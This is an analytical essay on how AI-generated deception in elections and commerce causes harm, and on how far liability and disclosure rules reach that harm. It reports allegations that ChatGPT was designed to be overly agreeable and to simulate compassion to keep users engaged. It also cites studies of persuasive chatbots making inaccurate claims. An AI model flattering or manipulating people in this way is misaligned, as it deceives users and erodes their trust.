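It can also be hard to say whether an advertisement is deceptive. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran one in which his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, appeared to rewrite the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal reports that the words came from remarks Talarico had made, but the scene was invented. A notice about AI appeared after 20 seconds. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six other AI-made advertisements mocking Talarico. According to PolitiFact, one showed a lifelike Talarico praising Jesus as "a radical feminist" at an event that never took place. Talarico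 was not a party to any exchange between the advertisers and their viewers, so any money spent answering them and any damage to his reputation were externalities.

Talarico won the Texas Senate race even though he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). No Democrat had won a Senate election in Texas since 1988 (McFall, 2026, *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms*). The deepfakes didn't decide that race, but they may still have moved votes. Democrats did unusually well across the country, and Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes. The same national swing makes it hard to learn anything from the defeat of the party that used AI most.

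Experiments can separate a message's effect from the rest of a campaign. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025), the pro-Harris chatbot described earlier moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by only about 1.5 points. In Poland, chatbots told not to use facts were much less persuasive. Some of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate, and in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

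Only the part of the 3.9-point effect that came from false claims counts as harm, and the experiment didn't isolate it. A voter who changes her mind because of a true and relevant fact has probably gained from the conversation. The 3.9 points also measure movement on a preference scale, not the percentage of people who changed their vote. Most people began far from the middle of the scale and stayed on the same side.

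About a third of the effect remained after a month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, it would halve about every 19 days, and a message sent four days before the vote would keep about 86 per cent of its effect on polling day. A late lie would therefore be more effective than one sent a month before the vote, even if the other side had plenty of time to answer it.

In research at Utah Valley University, deepfakes swayed opinion as much as real media did, and viewers found them at least as credible, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. Deepfakes that are only as convincing as real recordings may still do harm, because a campaign can use them to show an opponent saying something damaging that the opponent never said.

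A sender can also lose votes by using a deepfake. In a survey that Greenwood describes, 95 per cent of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that such advertising might backfire, and cites the criticism that Andrew Cuomo received for AI-made advertisements about Zohran Mamdani in New York's mayoral race. If voters do punish the sender, the sender bears part of the harm even without a lawsuit. But people don't always vote the way their survey answers suggest.

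There is still no good evidence that AI-generated content has changed the result of a national election. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence of an effect on European elections in 2024. The most disputed case is Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. ABC News' *AI is helping shape the 2024 presidential race* describes fake audio clips, circulated days before the vote, in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging it. The party finished second, about five percentage points behind the winner. That would be a large effect for the clips to have had, but researchers can't determine what the result would have been without them.

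Small elections are different. In the earlier example of the hospital video, 7,000 voters still believed it after a correction. Suppose 3 per cent of them switch from the candidate to her rival. She loses 210 votes and her rival gains 210, so the gap between them changes by 420. If she would have won by fewer than 420 votes without the video, it costs the county's residents $60 million. Otherwise, they lose nothing through the result.

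If one such race in 50 is close enough for the video to change the result, the expected harm from a video like this is $1.2 million, even though 49 of the 50 videos change nothing. A sceptic could examine a few dozen fakes, correctly conclude that none of them altered a result, and still underestimate the average harm. Nearly all of the $1.2 million is external. Each voter who believed the video bears about one 30,000th of the loss from a wrong result, as does each resident who saw through it.

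### Trust

Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Axios that Americans increasingly doubt what elite institutions tell them, and that AI adds to this doubt (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026). The fall in trust is easy to document, but AI's contribution is much harder to measure because Americans' trust in politicians and the press was declining long before deepfakes existed.

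Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante, Felix Hagemeister and Ananya Sen (2025) tested the effect of AI directly by working with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, which showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a reader from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. Trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations, or from the middle to about the 46th percentile, and trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also fell.

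Yet these readers then visited the newspaper's website and app 2.5 per cent more often. Five months later, they were about a third less likely than other readers to have cancelled their subscriptions.

This supports the earlier argument that a good reputation becomes more valuable as misinformation spreads, at least for publishers that already have one. A new local website that reports accurately but has no reputation could lose readers for the same reason the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* gained them. The experiment couldn't show this, because it followed readers of only one newspaper. It also raised concern by giving people a difficult task rather than by deceiving them about the news. Constant reporting about deepfakes might therefore lower trust even where few deepfakes circulate, as Simon and Altay feared.

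Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) found a similar effect with an actual deepfake. They showed about 2,000 British people versions of a video in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. People were more likely to become uncertain than to believe the fake, and those who became uncertain trusted news on social media less. Most of the damage in that study was therefore among people who were not deceived, so counting deceived voters would not measure it.

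Doubt can also help people who did something wrong. As the public learns about deepfakes, a politician can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake, which the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely wrote that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. Thousands of people had been there, and other photographs and videos confirmed the crowd was real, but a recording of a private conversation usually has no such witnesses.

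The logic is the same as in Akerlof's market for used cars. Suppose 5 per cent of convincing recordings of politicians are fake. Someone who knows nothing else about a recording should be 95 per cent confident that it is real. If the share of fakes rises to 40 per cent, that confidence should fall to 60 per cent, even when the recording is genuine. The people who made the fakes thereby harm journalists, witnesses and victims who need a recording as evidence. Those harmed could not realistically sue, because no single fake caused the loss of confidence.

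Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, and some then read a hypothetical response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. These false denials increased support for the politician and worked better than apologising or saying nothing, but they were largely ineffective when participants had seen a video of the scandal instead of reading about it. The denials didn't reduce general trust in the media.

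These results suggest that the liar's dividend is real but video used to be fairly well protected from it. The experiments predate AI that can make convincing video from a text prompt, so that protection may now be weaker. Repeating the experiments with the same scandals would show how much has changed.

The harm also depends on how long doubt and false beliefs last. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet treat misinformation as a stock that grows as producers add new lies and shrinks as old ones lose their relevance. If producers add lies at a constant rate I, and a share δ (delta) of the stock loses its relevance each week, the stock settles at I/δ. With δ at 10 per cent, the public is exposed to ten weeks' worth of lies at any time, and with δ at 2 per cent, to 50 weeks' worth, even though producers lie at the same rate. The model uses the same δ for lies and truths, which is convenient but untested.

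### Measurements that would settle the dispute

An online marketplace could run one experiment to measure how much money buyers and honest sellers lose to false AI-written product descriptions. It would give sellers an AI writing tool in randomly chosen product categories only. Researchers would buy a sample of products in every category, compare them with their descriptions and work out how much buyers had overpaid. They would also record the sales of sellers whose descriptions were accurate. Assigning the tool by category is important because, if only some sellers of watch cases had it, their false claims could also hurt the comparison group of sellers without it.

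If honest sellers' sales did not fall, the case for new rules in marketing would rest mostly on the harm to deceived buyers, whom existing law already tries to protect. If those sales fell sharply while refunds and complaints barely changed, the market would be failing in a way that would not show up in buyers' lawsuits or fraud statistics.

Researchers can estimate a fake's effect on votes by measuring the effect of a correction instead of spreading a false message themselves. When a fake is already circulating across a state, they could promptly send a correction to randomly chosen voting precincts and compare the results with those elsewhere in the state. The difference would show how many votes the correction won back, which is a minimum estimate of how many the fake had moved.

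If precinct results typically differ by about five percentage points from what past elections would predict, such a test would need about 390 precincts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point effect. Few counties have that many, so the test could work for a fake about a candidate for governor but not for the hospital video. To study local races, researchers would have to combine many small cases, which would require a record of fakes that changed nothing as well as those that made the news.

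To measure the harm to trust, surveys should test whether people believe real and fake recordings, not only ask whether they trust the media. Suppose people believe 90 of 100 real recordings and 50 of 100 fakes, and a year later they believe 70 of the real ones and 30 of the fakes. They are fooled less often, but they are no better at telling the two apart, since they judge 140 of the 200 recordings correctly in both years. They just believe fewer recordings of both kinds, which harms honest people who have genuine ones. Repeating the test every year would show whether viewers are getting better at detecting fakes or only becoming more doubtful of all recordings.

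## How much of the harm has liability reached?

Courts and agencies have been applying existing law to AI-made deception since at least 2024. They have had the most success against established companies that misled their own customers. Senders who ignore a judgment have mostly kept their money, and the developers and platforms that helped them are often not liable.

### Sellers and their chatbots

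Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive acts in commerce. The false silicone claim is deceptive under the FTC's test, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so buyers have to rely on state consumer-protection laws, most of which let them sue.

The FTC also has trouble getting buyers' money back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the method the agency had used for decades to obtain refunds through the courts. Unless the lie breaks a specific rule, the agency now usually has to win a case before its own commissioners, then go to court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It might well settle for a promise to stop when the loss is as small as a $14 overpayment on a watch case.

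The Lanham Act lets an advertiser's rivals, but not consumers, sue over a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising if the statement matters to buyers and hurts the rival's sales or reputation. If the statement is literally false, courts generally presume that it deceived people. If it is misleading, the rival usually needs a survey of buyers to show that it did. A court can order the advertiser to stop, hand over its profits and pay up to three times the rival's losses.

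The Lanham Act is the closest American law comes to charging a seller for the external harm of a false claim, but it suits large companies better than small ones. In the earlier example, false listings cost honest sellers 5,000 sales of silicone cases. If ten sellers share that loss equally and each sale would have earned $8, each seller loses $4,000, which would pay for only a little of a lawyer's time. If one of them did sue and stopped the false listings, the other nine would benefit too.

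The FTC's best-known AI cases mostly concern false claims about AI products rather than false claims written by AI. Of the five cases it announced together in September 2024, three were business-opportunity scams promising to help people earn money with AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. In another, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" that it had never tested against a human lawyer. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which had advertised an AI-text detector as 98 per cent accurate, although it scored 53 per cent in a test on general writing. A human copywriter could have written all of these claims. The cases show that the test for deception works on new products, but they are little evidence of how often the agency would catch an AI system inventing a product's material.

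In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a false statement by its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that travellers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not allow applications after travel, as another page on its website explained. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

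The tribunal found Air Canada negligent and did not apply strict liability. It said the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on a contract but never produced the relevant terms. It also didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT was released. Still, a company would struggle to explain why the outcome should be different for a newer system.

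Moffatt had unusually good evidence: a screenshot of the conversation, receipts for both flights and a correct price to compare them with. Other passengers may have received the same answer and given up when the airline refused a refund. Air Canada's payment covered one passenger's loss, so it would deter carelessness only if most misled passengers also pursued claims.

### The Biden robocall

The most thoroughly litigated political deepfake is the fake Biden robocall of January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, nearly 10,000 calls went out telling people to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging them. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he did so without the knowledge of his client Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden.

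The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. When it proposed the fine, the FCC (2024) alleged that he had spoofed the calls, meaning he had displayed a false caller ID. He could have played the same recording from his own number without breaking the caller-ID law, although other telephone rules would still have applied. The carrier that transmitted the calls, Lingo Telecom, had agreed the month before to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully.

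New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not approved it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. A jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

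The League of Women Voters and three people who had received the call brought a civil suit. All three had recognised the call as fake, and they all voted. They could claim damages without proving that any votes had changed, because federal telephone law and two New Hampshire election laws set fixed sums for each victim. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) added these up to $2,500 a person and tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly.

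If each of the 10,000 recipients had been awarded $7,500, Kramer would have owed $75 million. Only three sued, so he owed $22,500. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he had ignored the suit, would not pay the three voters and had refused to pay the FCC's fine. The League of Women Voters won a promise from two firms that had helped send the calls that they would adopt a plan to prevent similar ones, but the plan does not compensate the recipients.

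Kramer's refusal to pay the FCC may cost him nothing for years. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines, in a case about telephone companies, because the fines are not binding by themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Justice Department must first sue, within five years of the FCC's order, and prove the case to a jury from scratch. For Kramer, the deadline would be September 2029. No interest accrues in the meantime, so at an interest rate of 5 per cent, paying a $6 million fine after five years is equivalent to paying $4.7 million today.

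The largest agreed payment therefore came from the carrier, which had a business to protect and needed the FCC's goodwill. This supports the argument for making intermediaries liable when senders won't pay. But most of the laws in this case apply only to telephone calls, so they would not cover the supporter who posted the hospital video on a social network. The suit also relied on a ban on intimidating voters, but the hospital video doesn't intimidate voters, and American courts disagree about whether private citizens can sue under that ban.

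Prosecutors have had more success against commercial fraud, where the victims have lost money. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers* (2026) reports more than 800 defendants in over 400 cases since March, covering scams both with and without AI. These cases show that the government can prosecute many senders at once when it decides to spend the money. The number of defendants is still small relative to the $21 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime in a year.

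### Developers

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a tool for producing customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool could turn a few words from a subscriber into any number of detailed reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. The agency argued that a company may not supply others with the means to deceive, the same theory it had used against Winsted Hosiery over false wool labels. In December 2024 it banned Rytr for 20 years from selling such a service.

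Two Republican commissioners had dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, argued that the tool had both lawful and unlawful uses, and that nobody had alleged Rytr knew of any deception, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson later became the agency's chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. It found that the facts in the original complaint did not amount to a violation, and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

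The objection about knowledge is reasonable for a general writing assistant, which may produce far more honest emails than fake reviews. It is weaker for a tool that writes reviews in a customer's voice without checking that the customer is real. The developer can also notice a subscriber who generates tens of thousands of reviews much more easily than an agency can, because the agency sees only the finished reviews, scattered across many websites.

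Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) suggests that enforcement is moving from the makers of such tools to the businesses that publish fake reviews. The FTC has sent companies letters reminding them of its rule on reviews. This shift puts the cost on the party who decides to lie, but the agency must find thousands of small businesses one at a time.

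Private plaintiffs have also found it hard to hold a developer responsible for false output. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT generated a false statement for a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the statement, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could not show negligence or any loss. A buyer misled by a shop's listing might have a stronger case, because a shop that copies ChatGPT's text into the listing does not copy OpenAI's warnings. But the developer would blame the shop for leaving them out.

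State governments have instead sued over what OpenAI told the public about its own product. Florida sued first, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while concealing serious risks. The suit also includes product liability and negligence claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). In September the state asked for a temporary injunction.

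Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, all under their consumer-protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had already built in protections for children and wanted industry-wide policies.

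Even if the states win, OpenAI would mainly be paying for misleading assurances about its own product. It would not owe anything for a false pitch that a shop wrote with ChatGPT. The allegation closest to AI-generated persuasion is that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and talk to it for longer. If a court accepted that this was deceptive, a developer whose assistant befriended customers and then recommended products for a commission would face a greater risk of liability.

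Nobody has collected anything from these suits yet, but states have made large companies pay before. Levy notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over child safety. A company the size of OpenAI can't avoid an attorney general the way a seller who disappears after a month can.

### What Europe's directives leave out

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help claimants prove their cases. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

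The revised Product Liability Directive survived and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers, including software makers, liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It also keeps some of the help for claimants in obtaining evidence and proving their case. A court can order disclosure, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant's account is likely to be true.

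But it would not help a buyer who merely overpaid. It also excludes damage to a company's property, invasions of privacy and discrimination, and it covers psychological harm only if medically recognised. Someone who became seriously ill after a defective AI health assistant recommended a useless cure might have a claim. Because only individuals can claim, it would not help an honest rival company.

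The withdrawn directive would have helped with any loss that national law recognised, which in some countries includes financial loss. Its withdrawal therefore matters most for the financial losses that deceptive selling usually causes. The directive would have done little for voters, who would still have had to prove that the false output changed the result.

Since 2022, EU law has given consumers the right to claim compensation or a lower price from the seller, or to end the contract, after a misleading commercial practice.

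### Section 230 and AI output

Section 230 shields an online service only if the information came from someone else, and not if the service was even partly responsible for creating or developing it. In a 2008 case about the housing website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses this protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

Three versions of the silicone claim show how this might apply to AI:

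- A seller writes the claim with ChatGPT and posts it on a marketplace. The claim still comes from the seller, so the marketplace is probably safe.
- The marketplace offers its own AI writing tool, which adds the word "silicone" to a description that did not mention it. The marketplace has helped to create the falsehood, so its protection is doubtful.
- A search engine's AI answer repeats the seller's claim in new words. The falsehood came from someone else but the sentence did not, and lawyers can argue this either way.

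Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230's protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said the same. A justice's comment at a hearing and the drafters' recollections carry some weight, but they don't bind judges.

Two decisions from 2024 narrowed Meta's protection for scam advertisements. In *Calise v. Meta*, people who had bought goods from fraudulent advertisers argued that Meta had promised in its terms to act against scam advertisements. An appeals court let their contract claims continue because they concerned Meta's own promise, but it held that Section 230 blocked their negligence claim. In *Forrest v. Meta*, an Australian mining billionaire sued over advertisements that used his likeness to promote fake investments. A trial judge refused to dismiss the case because Meta's advertising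 software might have helped determine what the advertisements looked like.

The *Forrest* reasoning could matter more as platforms write more of their customers' advertisements, because a platform that turns a rough product description into a finished video is harder to portray as a mere carrier. But *Forrest* and *Calise* each only allowed a case to proceed, and a platform could respond to *Calise* by promising less.

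Other countries protect platforms less. In the EU, a service that hosts illegal content generally loses its protection if it knows about the content and doesn't act quickly. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that courts should presume a platform liable for illegal content in paid advertisements unless it shows that it acted diligently. Paid advertisements are a sensible place to start, since the platform has taken money from the sender and had a chance to check the advertisement.

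### What scam advertisements are worth to Meta

In November 2025 Reuters published figures from internal documents in which Meta compared its income from suspicious advertisements with the likely penalties. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The advertisements that looked most clearly fraudulent brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

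Reuters also reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more. The higher charge could discourage scammers, rather like a Pigouvian tax, but Meta kept the money and the victims bore the losses. In early 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not allowed to take action that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue.

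Meta told Reuters that the documents gave a selective picture. It said that the 10 per cent estimate was rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months. The figures also include scams made without AI.

Revenue overstates what Meta would lose by rejecting these advertisements, because it could sell the space to someone else. If a scammer pays $10 for a thousand views and the next bidder would pay $8, rejecting the scam costs Meta $2. At that ratio, rejecting $7 billion of suspicious advertisements would cost $1.4 billion, plus the cost of checking and of turning away some honest advertisers. That is still more than the highest penalty Meta expected. Even if Meta had been certain to pay that penalty, it would have had little financial reason to change, apart from the users and advertisers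 it might lose.

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam advertisements in December 2025. A suit like this can change the company's financial incentives only if the company has to pay a large amount compared with what it earns from the advertisements.

### Making banks and platforms refund victims

Some countries require a bank or platform to refund people who fall for a scam, without the victims having to sue. The bank or platform can then try to recover the money from the scammer.

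| Place | Who pays | When they have to pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The sender's and recipient's payment firms, half each | After most fraudulent bank transfers, unless the customer was grossly careless | In force since October 2024 |
| EU | The victim's bank, which can then claim from a platform | The bank failed to prevent fraud or the scammer posed as the bank; the platform left up content it knew was fraudulent | Negotiators agreed the rules in November 2025 |
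| Singapore | The bank, then the telephone company | The firm failed in set duties to prevent certain phishing scams | In force since December 2024 |
| Australia | The bank, telephone company or platform at fault | The firm failed in its duties to prevent scams | Parliament passed the law in February 2025 |
| Taiwan | The advertising platform, jointly with the advertiser | The platform failed in its duties over fraudulent advertisements | Parliament passed the law in July 2024 |

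Britain's rule resembles strict liability, since even a careful bank has to pay. The other rules resemble negligence, which is cheaper for firms but makes victims' refunds depend on someone finding a firm at fault. British banks report that most of these frauds begin online, yet the websites where they begin contribute nothing to the refunds. Those platforms can see the deepfake that prompted a payment, when the bank can see only that the payment is unusual. The EU's plan is better in this respect, because it gives banks a reason to report fraudulent advertisements and platforms a reason to remove them.

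The watch-case buyer may already have a similar right by contract. Card networks let customers dispute a payment when goods are not as described, and the refund normally comes out of the seller's account. A seller with too many disputes can lose the ability to take cards. Disputes are probably a more realistic threat to a small dishonest shop than any lawsuit, but they depend on the buyer discovering that the case is plastic.

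### Lies without a plaintiff

None of these refund schemes applies to votes. Section 5 and the Lanham Act cover only commerce. Defamation law covers only false statements that damage the reputation of an identifiable person or organisation, and constitutional protection of speech makes such suits harder for politicians to win.

The candidate in the hospital video might be able to sue, because the video shows the candidate saying something they never said. If the supporter had instead made a fake news report that the hospital would close unless voters rejected a new tax, it could have harmed the county just as much without accusing anybody. A flattering lie about one's own candidate or a false crime statistic also leaves no obvious plaintiff. A voter who tried to sue would usually fail before the court considered the evidence, because American federal courts do not hear complaints about an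 injury that the plaintiff shares equally with the whole public.

Whether liability reaches a harm depends greatly on who the victim is. In 2023 Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit by Dominion over false claims that the company's voting machines had helped rig the 2020 presidential election. Dominion had contracts to lose and could afford the lawyers. Voters who lost confidence in a fair election received nothing. If the same broadcasts had blamed the fraud on no one in particular, Fox would probably have paid nothing.

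Legislators could give everyone who receives a deepfake the right to sue, as telephone law did for the people who received the robocall. On a social network, however, owing a fixed sum to each of 10,000 viewers could ruin a careless teenager, while a professional who stayed anonymous would pay nothing.

### Looking for signs of deterrence

Liability has reached false statements by known companies to their own customers, especially when the customer kept a record and lost a specific amount of money. It can also reach attacks on the reputation of a rich plaintiff. It has mostly missed small overpayments, honest rivals' lost sales, lies about public policy and the general loss of trust. The amount of money collected is a poor measure of success, because a law that deterred every lie would collect nothing.

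Refunds can also help victims without reducing fraud. The trade body UK Finance reported that losses from fraudulent bank transfers in the first half of 2025, soon after Britain's rule took effect, were about 12 per cent higher than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell. Nobody knows what the losses would have been without the rule. Banks may have stopped many small frauds while criminals concentrated on larger ones.

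The evidence from Taiwan is more encouraging. Reuters reported in December 2025 that scam advertisements there fell sharply after Meta began verifying advertisers under threat of heavy fines. Some of the blocked advertisements went to users in other countries instead. A study of Taiwan alone would therefore overstate how much fraud the law prevented, and one that compared Taiwan with its neighbours would overstate it further, because fraud in those countries had increased.

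Researchers could test whether liability deters false AI-written product claims by tracking the same kinds of product in a state that raises its damages and in distant states that don't. They would buy a random sample before and after the change and check each claim. If the share of claims that were false fell from 4 to 3 per cent in the first state and from 4 to 3.8 per cent elsewhere, the law would probably have prevented about 0.8 false claims per hundred claims made. Researchers would also need to count true claims, because a seller afraid of lawsuits might stop mentioning that a genuine silicone case is silicone.

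## Do disclosure rules change behaviour?

A disclosure rule can fail if the sender leaves the label off or if people see the label and believe the message anyway. Most American states with election-deepfake laws chose labels over bans, so the value of those laws depends on whether senders use the labels and audiences heed them.

### Seven in ten without a label

By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, and 69 per cent of them carried no AI disclaimer. The October figure in the table comes from Rogelberg (2026), *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

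| Date in 2026 | Advertisements counted | Share without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | More than 70% |

The rise may be due more to how the researchers counted advertisements than to changes in what campaigns did. They found some advertisements by searching for disclaimers, which favours labelled ones, and their own coders had only just started work in May. As the coders caught up, they were bound to find more unlabelled ones.

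Campaigns also spent more on the advertisements they didn't label. In September, unlabelled advertisements made up 78 per cent of the spending and averaged about $550,000 each, compared with $345,000 for labelled ones.

None of these figures is a violation rate. No federal law requires a disclaimer, 19 states had no deepfake law in June, and some state laws don't cover candidates for Congress. Many state laws apply only to realistic fakes of a person, while the Wesleyan count covers any known use of AI. If the law required labels on only 40 of the 164 advertisements, and 15 of those 40 had none, the violation rate would be 37.5 per cent, and the other 98 unlabelled advertisements would have broken no law. Nobody has published how many of the advertisements legally needed a label or how many of those lacked one.

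Complaints are an even worse guide to compliance. Michigan officials told Bridge Michigan that they had received one complaint about undisclosed AI in an advertisement since the state's law took effect in 2024. That could mean that campaigns are obeying the law or that nobody is checking. A rival has little reason to complain, since the maximum fine for a first offence is $250.

Oregon has a test case for its disclosure law. Jonathan Lockwood posted a flurry of AI videos while seeking the Republican nomination in a congressional district, and the state was still investigating them in July, after he had lost (OPB (2026)). He could be fined up to $10,000. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (2026), the case may depend on whether a reasonable person would have believed what the videos showed. Lockwood calls the complaint, which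 another congressional candidate filed, "frivolous".

### The complaint against Bruce Blakeman

New York requires a disclosure on "materially deceptive media" in political communications, but exempts parody and satire. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, relied on that exemption for much of 2026. Newsday identified at least 17 videos with apparent AI content that he posted between 1 January and 17 July (Hughes, 2026, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*). His AI advertisements have shown Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as thieves, professional movers and basketball players. Many ended with a disclosure, but some had none.

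A video from May shows why the exemption is hard to apply. It drew Hochul and Mamdani in the style of the cartoon *South Park*, so nobody could mistake the pictures for real footage, but the voices sounded realistic enough that they could have passed for genuine recordings. Blakeman's campaign called the video satire, and added a disclaimer in its social media posts only after a reporter asked, according to City & State's *State Democratic Party files formal complaint over Blakeman's AI use* (2026).

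On 10 August Jay Jacobs, who chairs the state Democratic Party, complained to the Board of Elections and asked it to enforce the disclosure rule consistently and make sure public matching funds weren't paying for advertisements that broke it. The board declined to comment. Blakeman's spokeswoman said Hochul was trying to distract voters from taxes and utility bills.

The campaign carried on, and by 2 September it had released a video that made Hochul and Mamdani look like people in a commercial for prescription medicine (Cole, 2026, *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*). *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes what appears to be the same video, which names its sponsor in small text throughout but never mentions AI. On 5 October the state paid Blakeman another $1.1 million in matching funds, which brought him to the programme's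 limit of $3.5 million. Two days later Jacobs filed a separate complaint about duplicated contributions in the campaign's accounts (Hughes, 2026, *Democrats file complaint against Bruce Blakeman over campaign finance reports*).

The board does not appear to have announced a decision on the AI complaint before the election or in the month after it, so the outcome and the scope of the satire exemption are unknown.

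Jacobs's request about matching funds was probably the strongest part of the complaint. A campaign that stands to lose $3.5 million has a much better reason to add a caption than one that risks losing $10,000 in Oregon. But the threat works only if officials can decide within weeks and can separate good complaints from tactical ones. In both New York and Oregon, the complaint came from a political opponent, who had reason both to look for violations and to exaggerate them.

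### What people do when they see a label

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. Every label made people less likely to believe the post's claim. But labels that only identified the image as AI-generated barely changed people's stated willingness to engage with the post, for example by sharing it. A more sceptical viewer may still share or vote as before, according to the Kansas Press Association article on deepfake laws.

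Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When a headline was labelled as AI-generated, people rated it less accurate and were less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. In a second experiment, they found that the effect arose because people assumed AI had written the whole story without human supervision.

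That kind of general doubt could drive honest sellers out of the watch-case market, even if disclosure exposed no false claims. In the earlier example, buyers would pay $13 when half the listings were true, and an honest seller of silicone cases made $1. If every seller used AI and had to disclose it, buyers might act as if only 40 per cent of listings were true. They would then pay at most $11.60, which is less than the $12 an honest seller needs.

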